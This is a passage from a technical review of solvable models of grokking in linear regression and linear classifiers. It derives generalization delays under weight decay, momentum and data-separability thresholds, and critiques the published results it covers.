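| 0.1 | 0.47 | 41 | 273 | 296 | 23 |
| 0.5 | 0.086 | 720 | 730 | 1,160 | 430 |
| 0.9 | 0.0026 | 56,000 | 2,400 | 22,900 | 20,500 |

At $\gamma = 0.9$ the formula is nearly three times too high. Even with $\epsilon$ at one millionth, the actual delay is only about 43,000 steps. The integrals themselves are reliable. Levi and colleagues found excellent agreement between them and training runs on 1,000 features, without fitting any parameters.

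### More features than samples

For $\gamma > 1$ there are more features than samples, and a fraction $1 - 1/\gamma$ of the eigenvalues is exactly zero. Training never reduces the student's error in those directions, so the test loss levels off at $1 - 1/\gamma$ while the training loss goes to zero. At $\gamma = 1.5$ the test loss stays at one third and the test accuracy for $\epsilon = 0.001$ near 4%. Without weight decay, the model therefore groks only when there are enough samples to determine the teacher, and the delay is long only when there are barely enough.

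With weight decay, the student's weights shrink even where $\nu = 0$. In those directions, weight decay removes the student's random starting weight but doesn't replace it with the teacher's, and each accounts for half of the initial error. At $\gamma = 1.5$ the test loss therefore settles near one sixth instead of one third, and accuracy rises only to about 6%. Levi and colleagues write that with weight decay the late behaviour for $\gamma > 1$ is the same as for $\gamma < 1$, but their own expression for the loss contradicts this.

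For $\gamma < 1$, weight decay can hurt, because it pulls the student away from a teacher that it would eventually have learned from the data. For small $\lambda$, the final test loss is $1/(1-\gamma)^2$ times the final training loss, a factor of 100 at $\gamma = 0.9$. With $\lambda = 0.001$, the test loss settles near 0.0001, low enough for 95% accuracy at $\epsilon = 0.001$. With $\lambda = 0.01$, it settles near 0.004, and accuracy stays at about 38% however long training continues.

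### Outputs, starting weights and label noise

Levi and colleagues find that the delay first grows and then shrinks as the number of outputs increases. It grows because their loss averages over the outputs, which divides the effective learning rate by the number of outputs and slows training. At $\gamma = 0.9$ and $\epsilon = 0.001$, the delay peaks at about 50 outputs. It then shrinks because of how they scale the starting weights. The initial loss is 1 divided by the number of outputs, so with 1,000 outputs it is already at the threshold $\epsilon$ before training begins. They attribute the decrease to accuracy approaching 100% for any loss as the number of outputs grows, but their formula implies that accuracy goes to zero if the loss stays above $\epsilon$.

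The delay grows slowly with the scale of the student's starting weights. Multiplying the weights by $\alpha$ multiplies both losses by $(1+\alpha^2)/2$, which is equivalent to dividing the threshold $\epsilon$ by the same number. Starting weights 45 times larger have the same effect as a threshold 1,000 times lower. At $\gamma = 0.9$, they roughly double the delay, from 20,500 steps to 43,000.

Levi and colleagues also state that noise in the training labels leaves the student's path unchanged. This holds only if the noise averages out of the gradient, which requires many more samples than features. A student that fully fits noisy labels ends with a test loss of $\gamma/(1-\gamma)$ times the noise variance, or nine times the variance at $\gamma = 0.9$. Noise would therefore spoil the late generalization near $\gamma = 1$, where the delay is longest.

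The solution also applies to networks with one hidden layer if the NTK stays at its initial value. Levi and colleagues make this approximation for a two-layer linear network, where it changes only the effective learning rate. The predicted curves match runs with 50 and 200 hidden neurons, and a network with 200 tanh neurons also follows them well. These networks train lazily, so the agreement extends the fixed-feature account but does not test it against feature learning.

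### What the accuracy threshold explains

The identity for the test loss supports Levi and colleagues' claim that the sharp rise in accuracy is an artifact of the threshold. Because the training loss only falls, the test loss falls more and more slowly throughout training, and nothing in the student speeds up when the accuracy rises.

Test accuracy also climbs throughout the delay, and the rise looks like a late jump only because Levi and colleagues plot time on a logarithmic axis. At $\gamma = 0.9$ and $\epsilon = 0.001$, test accuracy is 17% when training accuracy reaches 95%, after 2,400 steps. It is 47% after 10,000 steps, 68% after about 14,700 and 95% after 22,900. In the division run of Power and colleagues, by contrast, test accuracy stayed close to chance for most of the delay.

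As in the two-direction example, though, the lag is already present in the losses. When the student has fit its training data, the test loss is 87 times the training loss. Levi and colleagues write that their mechanism is "clearly not a general theory of grokking", and whether a threshold explains the jump in other models is a separate dispute.

### Ridge regression with a zero teacher

Xu and colleagues prove that weight decay can produce grokking when there are more features than samples, a case in which Levi and colleagues found none. They write that Levi and colleagues leave out weight decay, but the results above show that Levi and colleagues include it. Xu and colleagues instead improve on that work by giving a proof with explicit bounds and by not requiring Gaussian inputs.

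The student model computes $\theta\cdot\phi(x)$, where $\phi$ maps the input to $m$ fixed features and $m$ exceeds the number of samples $n$. This covers any network in which only the last layer is trained. Training minimizes squared error with weight decay, which is ridge regression.

The simplest case is a teacher that always answers zero. Let $\hat\Sigma$ be the covariance of the features on the training set. Each step of gradient descent is

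$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta\hat\Sigma\theta - \eta\lambda\theta.$$

Split $\theta$ into a part $\theta_\parallel$ in the span of the training features and a part $\theta_\perp$ perpendicular to all of them. The perpendicular part has no effect on any training prediction, and $\hat\Sigma\theta_\perp = 0$, so only weight decay acts on it:

$$\theta_\perp(t) = (1-\eta\lambda)^t\,\theta_\perp(0).$$

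Each step multiplies the size of the other part, $\theta_\parallel$, by at most $1-\eta\mu-\eta\lambda$, where $\mu$ is the smallest nonzero eigenvalue of $\hat\Sigma$. The training loss depends only on $\theta_\parallel$, so it falls at least as fast as $(1-\eta\mu-\eta\lambda)^{2t}$.

For the test loss, Xu and colleagues need a lower bound. The starting weights are independent Gaussians with variance $\sigma^2$, and $\theta_\perp$ has at least $m-n$ dimensions, so its squared length starts near $(m-n)\sigma^2$ or above. It is at least half of that with probability $1-2e^{-(m-n)/32}$ or better. If $\kappa$ is the smallest eigenvalue of the feature covariance on fresh inputs, then

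$$L_{\text{test}}(t) \ge \kappa\,(1-\eta\lambda)^{2t}\,\frac{(m-n)\sigma^2}{2}.$$

The whole weight vector also shrinks by at least a factor of $1-\eta\lambda$ per step, so the test loss eventually reaches zero. Making $\lambda$ much smaller than $\mu$ barely affects the fit to the training data and delays generalization for as long as one likes. All three facts of grokking follow without new features or an accuracy threshold.

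### The general theorem

The main theorem replaces the zero teacher with any teacher $\theta^*\cdot\phi(x)$ that uses the same features. It assumes that no feature vector is longer than $b$. For a training threshold $\epsilon$, a test threshold $c \ge \epsilon$ and a failure probability $\delta$, it requires the following, up to constant factors:

- The number of samples $n$ is at least $b^4|\theta^*|^4\ln(1/\delta)/\epsilon^2$.
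- The surplus of features $m-n$ is at least the largest of $\ln(1/\delta)$, $|\theta^*|^2/\sigma^2$ and $c/(\kappa\sigma^2)$.
- The weight decay $\lambda$ is at most the smaller of $\epsilon/|\theta^*|^2$ and $b\sqrt\epsilon/|\theta^*|$.

The learning rate must also be below $1/(\lambda+b^2)$. The surplus of features gives the student a large initial test error. The limit on weight decay keeps the penalty from preventing a good fit to the training data, and the large sample ensures that the final solution generalizes.

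Under these conditions, the last step $t_1$ with a training loss above $\epsilon$ and the first step $t_2$ with a test loss below $c$ satisfy

$$t_1 \le \frac{\ln\left(6b^2|\theta(0)|^2/\epsilon\right)}{2\eta\mu}, \qquad t_2 \ge \frac{1}{4\eta\lambda}\ln\frac{(m-n)\sigma^2}{2\left(\sqrt{c/\kappa}+|\theta^*|\right)^2}.$$

The factor 4 comes from a generous approximation in the proof, and Xu and colleagues tighten it to 2.02 when $\eta\lambda \le 0.01$.

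The proof that the student finally generalizes uses a different argument from the two time bounds. Gradient descent converges to the ridge solution, whose weight vector is never longer than the teacher's because the teacher fits the data perfectly. Linear functions with short weight vectors can't fit arbitrary labels on a large sample, so with enough samples a low training loss guarantees a low test loss.

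### The default experiment

In their main experiments, Xu and colleagues use $n = 100$ samples and $m = 1{,}000$ Gaussian features of variance $1/m$. The teacher has length 1, and the other settings are $\sigma^2 = 1$, $\lambda = 0.0001$, $\eta = 1$ and 0.01 for both thresholds. By the Marchenko–Pastur law, $\mu$ is about $0.47/100 = 0.0047$, which is 47 times the weight decay. The bounds for this setting become

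$$t_1 \le \frac{\ln(14m\sigma^2/\epsilon)}{2\eta\mu} \approx \frac{14.2}{0.0094} \approx 1{,}500, \qquad t_2 \ge \frac{\ln\frac{(m-n)\sigma^2}{8m\epsilon}}{2.02\,\eta\lambda} \approx \frac{2.42}{0.000202} \approx 12{,}000.$$

The actual gap is wider. If we average over the eigenvalues, the student fits the training data at about step 210, when the test loss has fallen only from about 1.0 to 0.87. From then on, the test loss is close to $0.9\,e^{-2\eta\lambda t} + 0.0009$, which reaches 0.01 at about step 23,000. The student therefore performs badly on the test data for thousands of steps by any measure. With $\lambda = 0.01$, the same estimates give about step 100 for fitting the training data and step 230 for the test loss to reach 0.01, so tuning the weight decay removes nearly all of the delay.

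Xu and colleagues varied the settings one at a time, and the measured times followed the trends of the bounds. The time to generalize was inversely proportional to $\lambda$. Fewer samples led to a faster fit, the number of features hardly mattered, and the times to fit and to generalize both grew with the logarithm of $\sigma^2$. A two-layer network with both layers training showed similar trends, although only for the zero teacher.

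### What the student learns late

The default experiment has a serious weakness as an example of generalization. The teacher's outputs have a mean square of only 0.001, so a student that always outputs zero has a test loss of 0.001, a tenth of the threshold. The trained student does hardly better, with a final test loss of about 0.0009, because with 100 samples and 1,000 equally strong features, about 90% of the teacher's squared weight lies in directions that the training data leave unconstrained. Between step 210 and step 23,000, the student loses its random starting weights but learns nothing more about the teacher.

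The general theorem formally excludes this setting, because its proof requires tens of millions of samples for these values. Even with that many samples, if the features are equally strong, the theorem covers only teachers so weak that predicting zero already counts as generalizing. The features' variance $\kappa$ is then at most $b^2/m$, so predicting zero gives a test loss of at most $b^2|\theta^*|^2/m$. This is always below $\epsilon$, because $m$ exceeds $n$ and the theorem requires such a large $n$.

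Unequal features avoid the problem. If the teacher depends on a few strong features, a moderate sample can determine it, and the student can learn it early. The student's test error stays high until weight decay removes its large random weights on many weak features. This would be real, late generalization, but the student learns about the teacher during the fast phase, and the slow phase only removes the random weights. Levi and colleagues' student with $\gamma < 1$, by contrast, is still learning about the teacher at the very end, from directions in which the training inputs barely vary.

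### Momentum and the directions that matter

Most practical training uses momentum, which adds to each step a fraction $\beta$ of the previous one. Kim solves linear models with momentum exactly, one step at a time, without assuming a small learning rate. Let $q_k$ be the student's weight at step $k$ along a direction that has no effect on the training predictions. Only weight decay acts on it, so

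$$q_{k+1} = q_k + \beta(q_k - q_{k-1}) - \eta\lambda q_k.$$

Trying $q_k = \rho^k$ turns this into a quadratic equation,

$$\rho^2 - (1+\beta-\eta\lambda)\rho + \beta = 0.$$

If $\eta\lambda < (1-\sqrt\beta)^2$, both solutions are real. The larger one, $\rho_0$, controls the late decay and is approximately $1-\eta\lambda/(1-\beta)$. The number of steps until the weight falls from $q_0$ to a small value $q$ is therefore

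$$k \approx \frac{1-\beta}{\eta\lambda}\ln\frac{q_0}{q}.$$

Momentum shortens the delay because it adds up past gradients with weights $1, \beta, \beta^2, \dots$, which sum to $1/(1-\beta)$. A small but steady gradient therefore has $1/(1-\beta)$ times its normal effect. Once $\eta\lambda$ exceeds $(1-\sqrt\beta)^2$, the weight oscillates, and the oscillation shrinks by a factor of $\sqrt\beta$ per step regardless of the weight decay, so raising $\lambda$ further does not shorten the delay. With $\beta = 0.95$ and $\eta = 0.05$, this threshold is at $\lambda \approx 0.013$.

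This speed-up occurs only if the weight decay passes through the momentum. That is the case for coupled decay, in which the penalty is part of the loss. Decoupled decay shrinks the weights directly in each step and leaves the momentum alone, so the rate is just $\eta\lambda$ and the delay is longer by a factor of about $1/(1-\beta)$. Kim measured both with $\eta = 0.05$, $\lambda = 0.002$ and $\beta = 0.95$:

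| Weight decay | Decay rate per step | Steps to shrink a weight 100-fold |
|---|---|---|
| Coupled | 0.00208 | 2,200 |
| Decoupled | 0.00010 | 46,000 |

The two methods are identical without momentum, so a formula for the delay that omits $\beta$ can be wrong by a factor of 20 at a common setting. Kim doesn't analyse adaptive optimizers, which rescale the step for each weight.

Kim also divides the unconstrained directions into those that change predictions on new inputs, which Kim calls the grokking subspace, and those that change no predictions. Kim's test model has 60 weights acting on 20-dimensional inputs and is trained on 8 samples. The training data constrain 8 directions, another 12 form the grokking subspace, and the remaining 40 are irrelevant. The weights in the last two groups shrink at exactly the same rate, but only those in the grokking subspace contribute to the slow decay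 of the test loss. The overall weight norm includes both groups, so it can keep falling without any effect on generalization.

Shrinking the weights in the grokking subspace doesn't always reduce the error. Suppose the teacher's weight along one of these directions is 1 and the student's is 3. As weight decay takes the student's weight from 3 to 0, the squared error falls from 4 to 0 and then rises to 1. In general, the error is $(q-w^*)^2$, where $q$ is the student's weight and $w^*$ is the teacher's, and it differs from its final value by $q^2 - 2w^*q$. If $w^* = 0$, this difference is positive and decays as $\rho_0^{2k}$. Otherwise, the second term dominates late in training, so the difference decays only as $\rho_0^k$ and can have either sign. The test loss may therefore approach its final value from below. Kim proves the corresponding result for the whole test loss. The test loss is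 guaranteed to fall steadily late in training only if the teacher has no weight in these directions or the contributions from several of them cancel, and training can't produce either condition.

Kim checked the decay rates for 36 combinations of learning rate, weight decay and momentum, and all matched the exact solution to within 0.01%. Runs in which Kim rescaled the slow component by hand also matched. Kim notes that this agreement verifies the algebra and the code, because the test model satisfies every assumption of the theory.

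### The amount of data

The two theories with weight decay do not account well for the effect of dataset size. In Kim's solution, the rate at which the slow weights shrink doesn't depend on the number of samples. In the bound of Xu and colleagues, $n$ appears only inside a logarithm, so halving the default sample from 100 to 50 raises the earliest possible time of generalization by only about 2%. Power and colleagues measured a 40–50% increase in generalization time for each 1% cut in data. Without weight decay, as in their million-step run, both theories predict an infinite delay.

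The model of Levi and colleagues needs no weight decay, and its delay can be very sensitive to the number of samples. According to their formula, removing 1% of the samples lengthens the delay by about a quarter at $\gamma = 0.9$, but by only 3.5% at $\gamma = 0.5$. A fixed-feature account of the transformer experiments would thus have to explain why a network trained on a quarter of an arithmetic table is so close to the point where the samples only just determine the answer.

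## Classifiers near a critical amount of data

In linear regression without weight decay, the delay is long only when the training samples barely outnumber the features. Some solvable classifiers behave similarly. They never generalize fully with less than a minimum amount of data, and do so very late with slightly more. In *Grokking at the Edge of Linear Separability*, Beck, Levi and Bar Sinai (2025) conjecture that grokking in general occurs near such thresholds. The threshold differs between models, partly because a classifier only has to get the sign of its output right.

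### Two classes with a gap between them

Žunkovič and Ilievski, whose tensor-network experiments came up earlier, also solve two small classifiers in *Grokking phase transitions in learning local rules with gradient descent*. The first has a single input $x$. Positive examples start at $x = g$ and thin out exponentially beyond it, and negative examples mirror them below $-g$. The model answers "positive" when $x$ exceeds a threshold $b$, which gradient flow on the squared error moves towards the mean $\bar x$ of the training inputs:

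$$b(t) = \bar x + (b(0) - \bar x)\,e^{-t}.$$

Suppose $b$ starts too far to the right. The last training error disappears when $b$ passes the smallest positive training input $x_{\min}$, and the last test error disappears when $b$ passes $g$. The delay is therefore

$$t_G = \ln\frac{x_{\min} - \bar x}{g - \bar x}.$$

If $\bar x$ is larger than $g$, the threshold stops too early and some test errors remain forever. If $\bar x$ is just below $g$, the threshold reaches $g$ but has almost stopped by then, which physicists call critical slowing down. The amount of data matters because $\bar x$ is random, with a typical size of $0.7/\sqrt N$ for $N$ examples per class, so the model usually succeeds once $N$ is well above $1/(2g^2)$.

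The delay grows only logarithmically near the critical point, so it is rarely long. In the example that Žunkovič and Ilievski plot, $g = 1$, $\bar x = 0.7$, $b(0) = 21$ and each class has ten examples. The smallest positive input would typically be about 1.1. With that value, the model fits the training data at $t \approx 3.9$ and reaches zero test error only 0.3 later. To produce visible grokking, they moved every training example 5 units away from the boundary. The model then fits the training data at $t \approx 1.3$, and the delay is 2.9. But the chance of drawing 20 examples that far out is $e^{-100}$, and they acknowledge that typical datasets in their models don't grok.

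### Success rates and the two penalties

The grokking probability is the chance that a random training set leads to zero test error, whether early or late. With two examples per class, it is $1 - (1 + 2g)e^{-4g}$. Weight decay (an L2 penalty) of strength $\lambda$ replaces $g$ with $g(1+\lambda)$, and an L1 penalty, $\lambda_1|b|$, replaces it with $g + \lambda_1$. For a narrow gap of $g = 0.01$, the probability is 2.0% without a penalty, 2.2% with $\lambda = 0.1$ and 21% with $\lambda_1 = 0.1$. The L1 penalty has a larger effect because its pull on $b$ stays constant as $b$ approaches zero, while the pull of weight decay fades.

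The second model has $D$ inputs. Each class fills a ball of radius 1, with the centres at distance $g > 1$ on either side of the origin along the first axis, and the classifier is a plane through the origin. Test errors are the part of each ball that the plane cuts off. A thin slice of height $h$ has a volume proportional to $h^{(D+1)/2}$, so the test error vanishes as

$$E \propto (t_0 - t)^{(D+1)/2},$$

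where $t_0$ is the time at which it reaches zero. The power is called the critical exponent, and in the one-input model it is 1. Žunkovič and Ilievski describe this as a second-order phase transition, in which the error reaches zero continuously, unlike the first-order transitions that other theories find in networks. The transition is hardly visible in many dimensions. At $D = 10$ the exponent is 5.5, so halving the remaining time cuts the error by a factor of 45, and it is negligible long before $t_0$.

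The distribution of grokking times has two parts. With many samples, the weight on the first input settles quickly, at a rate of about $g^2$, and the other weights shrink slowly, at a rate of $\lambda + 1/(D+2)$. Some random starting weights lead to zero test error during the fast stage, with a range of delays. All the others reach it during the slow stage, after the same delay,

$$t_G = \frac{1}{2\left(\lambda + \frac{1}{D+2}\right)}\ln\frac{g^2}{g^2-1}.$$

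The published formula has fourth powers instead of squares because it treats the length of the whole weight vector as equal to its first component. For $D = 10$ without weight decay, the delay is 1.7 at $g = 2$ and 24 at $g = 1.01$, where the balls almost touch. The slow weights take 12 time units to shrink by a factor of $e$, so even the longer delay is only twice that.

L1 penalties look even better in this model. When the balls touch, weight decay alone never gives zero test error, whereas a well-chosen L1 penalty does so more than 90% of the time. But the setup favours L1, because the correct classifier uses only one input and L1 penalties set small weights to exactly zero. If the data were rotated so that the correct classifier used all the inputs equally, the results for weight decay would not change and the L1 advantage would disappear.

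Žunkovič and Ilievski tested the theory on their cellular-automaton task, training only the final linear classifier of the tensor network. As predicted, L1 beat weight decay at equal strength, and the grokking times mostly had two peaks. But weight decay lowered the success rate and often lengthened the delay, the opposite of what the ball model predicts. The measured critical exponents lay between 0.72 and 0.86, below the model's minimum of 1. To explain them, Žunkovič and Ilievski assume that inputs concentrate near the edge of the ball, with a density that grows as $r^{-\xi}$ at distance $r$ from the edge. This gives roughly the right exponent in two of three cases, but they measure $\xi$ between 1.2 and 1.8, and a probability density can't grow that fast because its total would be infinite. Late generalization became typical only when they trained the whole network, a case the solvable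 models don't describe.

### Logistic regression with a constant label

The model of Beck and colleagues produces much longer delays and uses ordinary random data. One feature is $+\mu$ for one class and $-\mu$ for the other, and the remaining $d$ features are Gaussian noise unrelated to the class. The student is a linear model trained with logistic loss, which falls roughly exponentially as the output for a correctly classified example grows.

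The problem becomes simpler if we multiply each input by its label. The first feature is then always $\mu$, the noise is still noise, and the correct output is positive for every example. The weight on a feature that never changes acts as a bias, so the task is equivalent to giving $n$ points of pure noise the same label with the model $w\cdot x + b$. The noise has standard deviation $\sigma$, which is its original size divided by $\mu$. On fresh data, the output is Gaussian with mean $b$ and standard deviation $\sigma|w|$, so

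$$\text{test accuracy} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{b}{\sigma|w|}\right),$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the share of a standard bell curve below $z$. Perfect generalization requires the bias to outgrow the weights on the noise without limit.

Whether it does depends on a geometric property of the training set. Beck and colleagues call the points separable from the origin if some plane through the origin has all of them on one side. To see why this matters, replace the logistic loss by the exponential one that it approaches late in training. With time again equal to steps times learning rate, gradient flow is

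$$\frac{dw}{dt} = \frac{e^{-b}}{n}\sum_i e^{-w\cdot x_i}x_i, \qquad \frac{db}{dt} = \frac{e^{-b}}{n}\sum_i e^{-w\cdot x_i}.$$

The bias enters the first equation only through the common factor $e^{-b}$, which changes the speed of $w$ but not its path. The weights therefore follow the same path as they would without a bias, which is the path of steepest descent on $F(w) = \frac1n\sum_i e^{-w\cdot x_i}$.

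If the points are not separable, every direction of $w$ gives a negative output for at least one of them, so $F$ becomes very large when $w$ is long. The weights converge to a finite $w_\infty$ that minimizes $F$. The bias keeps growing like $\ln t$, and test accuracy goes to 100%.

If the points are separable, $F$ can always be lowered by making $w$ longer, so $w$ grows without limit too. Let $M$ be the margin, the largest possible distance from a plane through the origin to the nearest point when all the points lie on one side of the plane. The ratio $b/|w|$ then tends to $1/M$, and test accuracy levels off at $\Phi(1/(\sigma M))$. The noise alone is enough to classify the training set, and the student keeps using it.

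### The critical ratio

Wendel proved in 1962 that the probability that $n$ random points in $d$ dimensions are separable from the origin equals the probability of fewer than $d$ heads in $n - 1$ tosses of a fair coin. For large samples, the points are almost certainly separable if $d > n/2$ and almost certainly not if $d < n/2$, so the critical dimension ratio is $\gamma = 1/2$. The theorem requires only that the distribution be symmetric around the origin and that the points have no special alignment. Beck and colleagues also observed late generalization with other symmetric inputs, including Gaussians of very unequal variance.

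The test loss changes abruptly at the critical ratio. It goes to zero below $\gamma = 1/2$ and grows forever above it, because the student's confidence in its remaining mistakes keeps increasing. Final accuracy declines gradually as $\gamma$ rises past the critical ratio. Just above that ratio the margin is close to zero, so the accuracy limit $\Phi(1/(\sigma M))$ is still near 100%.

Just below $\gamma = 1/2$, the data are almost separable. The minimum $w_\infty$ is very far away, and the weights first grow towards it almost as if the data were separable. Large noise makes this growth fast, since the scaled weights $\sigma w$ move $\sigma^2$ times as fast as at $\sigma = 1$, while the bias grows only logarithmically. The student fits the training data with large weights on the noise and performs badly on test data until the bias catches up. With plain gradient descent, an arbitrarily long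 delay requires both $\gamma$ close to 1/2 and large $\sigma$. In runs with 40,000 samples and $\sigma = 5$, Beck and colleagues saw a marked delay only as $\gamma$ approached 1/2 from below.

### Two training points

Their one-dimensional example has a training set of two points, at 1 and $-m$, which stand for the extremes of a larger set. Both should get a positive output. The points are separable from the origin if $m$ is negative, and Beck and colleagues set $m = 1 - 2\gamma$ to match the critical ratio of the full problem. For positive $m$, the function to minimize is

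$$F(w) = \tfrac12\left(e^{-w} + e^{mw}\right), \qquad w_\infty = \frac{\ln(1/m)}{1+m}.$$

As $m$ goes to zero, $w_\infty$ grows without bound. If the noise is large enough for $w$ to reach $w_\infty$ immediately, only the bias $b$ keeps changing, with $db/dt = F(w_\infty)e^{-b}$. The training loss then falls as $1/t$ for large $t$. For test inputs from a standard normal distribution, the exponential loss is $e^{-b + w_\infty^2/2}$, which also falls as $1/t$ but from a far higher level. The test loss takes approximately $2e^{\frac12\ln^2(1/m)}$ times as long as the training loss to reach the same low value.

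Test accuracy reaches 95% when $b = 1.64\,w_\infty$. With $b$ starting at zero, the equations give:

| $\gamma$ | $m$ | $w_\infty$ | Test time ÷ training time, by loss | Time to 95% test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.45 | 0.1 | 2.1 | 13 | 45 |
| 0.495 | 0.01 | 4.6 | 62,000 | 3,400 |
| 0.4995 | 0.001 | 6.9 | 40 billion | 170,000 |

In all three rows, the student classifies both training points correctly before $t = 0.4$. The delay is therefore real by either measure, but its size depends heavily on which measure is used. The loss is dominated by rare test inputs far out in the tail that the student gets badly wrong, while accuracy counts each of them as one mistake.

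With finite samples, the boundary at $\gamma = 1/2$ is not sharp, so a dataset close enough to it for such a long delay may well be separable, in which case the test loss never comes down. For $n = 4{,}000$ and $\gamma = 0.495$, Wendel's formula gives a probability of about one quarter that a random dataset is separable.

An obvious objection to Beck and colleagues' gradient descent runs is that test accuracy rises from the start, unlike in the division run of Power and colleagues. Beck and colleagues answered it by training at $\gamma = 0.495$ with Adam, an adaptive optimizer. Test accuracy initially stayed at 50%, even with $\sigma = 1$. They attribute this to Adam enlarging the weights on the noise faster than the bias. The separability theory covers gradient descent, not Adam, so it doesn't predict how long this plateau lasts.

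Full generalization also depends on the informative feature being free of noise. When Beck and colleagues let that feature vary within each class, the delay remained, but test accuracy levelled off below 100% and test loss eventually rose. The same happened when 1% or 5% of the examples in the constant-label version had the opposite label.

### Test data near the boundary

Logistic regression doesn't always grok. In *Grokking in Linear Models for Logistic Regression*, Das, Vedantam and Lakshminarayanan (2026) draw points uniformly from a cube and label them by which side of a plane through the origin they lie on, leaving an empty strip 0.001 wide between the classes. The model they train has a bias term, although the correct boundary needs none. They count a run as grokking if test accuracy takes at least about 100 times as long as training accuracy to approach its maximum. On test data from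 the training distribution, test accuracy took 4 times as long with two input dimensions and the same time with 1,024.

The result was different for test points within 0.01 of the boundary. Training accuracy came within 0.1% of its maximum in about ten passes through the data, while accuracy on these test points took one million passes with two inputs and four million with 1,024. Das and colleagues also compare the times to reach the maximum itself, and report that test accuracy took 17,500 and 50,000 times as long as training accuracy. These factors are less convincing because they use training times of a few hundred passes, whereas the comparison with ordinary test data lists 500,000 or more. With those longer times, the factors would be 14 and 5.

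The explanation lies in the bias. The weights soon point in the right direction, and their length grows like $\ln t$. Early on, all the training points influence the bias, and with balanced classes it stays near zero. Later, only the support vectors, the points closest to the boundary, still produce a noticeable gradient. If they pull harder on one side, the bias moves towards

$$b_\infty = \tfrac12\ln\frac{A_+}{A_-},$$

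where $A_+$ and $A_-$ measure the pull of the support vectors in the two classes. This shifts the boundary away from the origin and makes accuracy on nearby points worse. The shift equals $|b|/|w|$, so the boundary returns as the weights grow, but only at the rate $1/\ln t$.

According to the formula, the last errors near the boundary disappear at about $t = e^{|b_\infty|}$. A time of five million would require $A_+/A_-$ to be around $10^{13}$ or $10^{-13}$, and unequal numbers of support vectors could not produce a ratio nearly that extreme with 1,000 training points per class. The formula also leaves out the learning rate. The experiments support the prediction that a larger imbalance lengthens the delay, but they do not support the predicted times.

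Das and colleagues also saw late improvement on adversarial inputs, which are inputs that an attack algorithm has altered slightly to cause mistakes. The improvement occurred with and without a trainable bias, so the drifting bias can't be its only cause.

These results are consistent with the theory of Beck and colleagues. With two inputs and a large sample, there is only one uninformative direction, so $\gamma$ is close to zero and their theory also predicts no long delay. With 1,024 inputs, $\gamma$ could be near 1/2, depending on the number of samples, but the theory assumes that the informative feature keeps the classes well apart, and here they almost touch. The two papers also measure different things. In Beck and colleagues' model, the late improvement is on ordinary test data. The strip within 0.01 of the boundary contains only about 0.3% of ordinary inputs, so a student can get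 nearly all of it wrong and still score above 99% on a standard test.

### A weak feature among many useless ones

Gning and Dohmatob use the same kind of data as Beck and colleagues, with one feature equal to $\varepsilon y$, where $y = \pm 1$ is the label, and $d$ features $z$ of pure Gaussian noise. The signal strength $\varepsilon$ is small. They change the loss to squared error and give the informative feature two weights that multiply each other:

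$$f = uv\,\varepsilon y + w\cdot z = \theta y + w\cdot z, \qquad \theta = \varepsilon uv.$$

The ideal student has $\theta = 1$ and $w = 0$. Test accuracy is $\Phi(\theta/|w|)$, by the same argument as before.

Let $B$ be the covariance matrix of the noise features on the training set and $a$ the average of $y_i z_i$, which measures their accidental correlation with the labels. If $u$ and $v$ start equal, gradient flow with weight decay on all the weights gives

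$$\frac{dw}{dt} = (1-\theta)a - (B+\lambda)w, \qquad \frac{d\theta}{dt} = 2\varepsilon\theta\,(1 - \theta - a\cdot w) - 2\lambda\theta.$$

The factor $\varepsilon$ slows the second equation but not the first. At the beginning, $\theta$ therefore hardly moves while the noise weights settle at $w = (1-\theta)B^{-1}a$ (ignoring the small $\lambda$), which is the best fit to the labels that noise can provide. Two averages describe this fit when the sample is large. Noise explains a fraction $\gamma$ of the labels' variance, so $a\cdot w = \gamma(1-\theta)$. The length of the noise weights is

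$$|w| = (1-\theta)\sqrt{\frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}}.$$

Training accuracy at the end of this fast stage is $\Phi\big((\gamma + \theta_0/(1-\theta_0))/\sqrt{\gamma(1-\gamma)}\big)$, where $\theta_0$ is the starting value of $\theta$. For $\gamma = 0.9$ and $\theta_0 = 0.01$, training accuracy is 99.9% and test accuracy is 50.1%.

Putting $a\cdot w = \gamma(1-\theta)$ into the second equation gives the slow stage:

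$$\frac{d\theta}{dt} = \frac{1}{\ell}\,\theta\,(1-\beta-\theta), \qquad \ell = \frac{1}{2\varepsilon(1-\gamma)}, \qquad \beta = \frac{\lambda}{\varepsilon(1-\gamma)}.$$

This is the logistic equation from population growth, so a small $\theta$ first grows exponentially and then levels off at $1-\beta$. Growth is slow because the signal is weak and because the classifier has already fit most of the labels using noise, which leaves only a fraction $1-\gamma$ of the error to drive learning. If $\gamma$ exceeds 1, the classifier can fit all the labels using noise, so nothing drives $\theta$ upward and test accuracy stays at chance.

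The critical ratio is therefore 1 here and 1/2 in the model of Beck and colleagues, on essentially the same data. Under squared error, the noise must reproduce every label exactly, which takes as many features as samples. Under logistic regression, it only has to match the labels' signs, so half as many features are enough.

### A delay of 3,100 time units

Take $\gamma = 0.9$, $\varepsilon = 0.01$, $\theta_0 = 0.01$, no weight decay and a target of 95% test accuracy. The time scale is

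$$\ell = \frac{1}{2\times 0.01\times 0.1} = 500.$$

Reaching 95% requires $\theta/|w| = 1.645$. Since $|w| = 3(1-\theta)$, this means $\theta/(1-\theta) = 4.93$, or $\theta = 0.83$. Without weight decay, the logistic equation makes $\theta/(1-\theta)$ grow as $e^{t/\ell}$ from its starting value of 1/99, so the target is reached at

$$t = 500\,\ln(99\times 4.93) = 500\times 6.19 \approx 3{,}100.$$

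At the learning rate of 0.5 that Gning and Dohmatob use for gradient descent, the delay is about 6,200 steps. If the noise weights start with length 1, their formula for the fast stage gives 95% training accuracy after only 3 or 4 time units.

| Time | $\theta$ | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.07 | 51% |
| 2,000 | 0.36 | 57% |
| 2,500 | 0.60 | 69% |
| 3,000 | 0.80 | 91% |
| 3,500 | 0.92 | over 99.9% |

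Test accuracy stays near chance for about two thirds of the delay and then climbs quickly. This pattern is visible on an ordinary time axis and doesn't require an error threshold. In this respect, the model resembles Power and colleagues' division run more closely than linear regression does.

The product $uv$ affects the shape of this curve but doesn't cause the slowness, since the two weights speed each other up as they grow. With a single weight on the informative feature, the time scale would be $1/(\varepsilon^2(1-\gamma)) = 100{,}000$, and the student would need about 177,000 time units.

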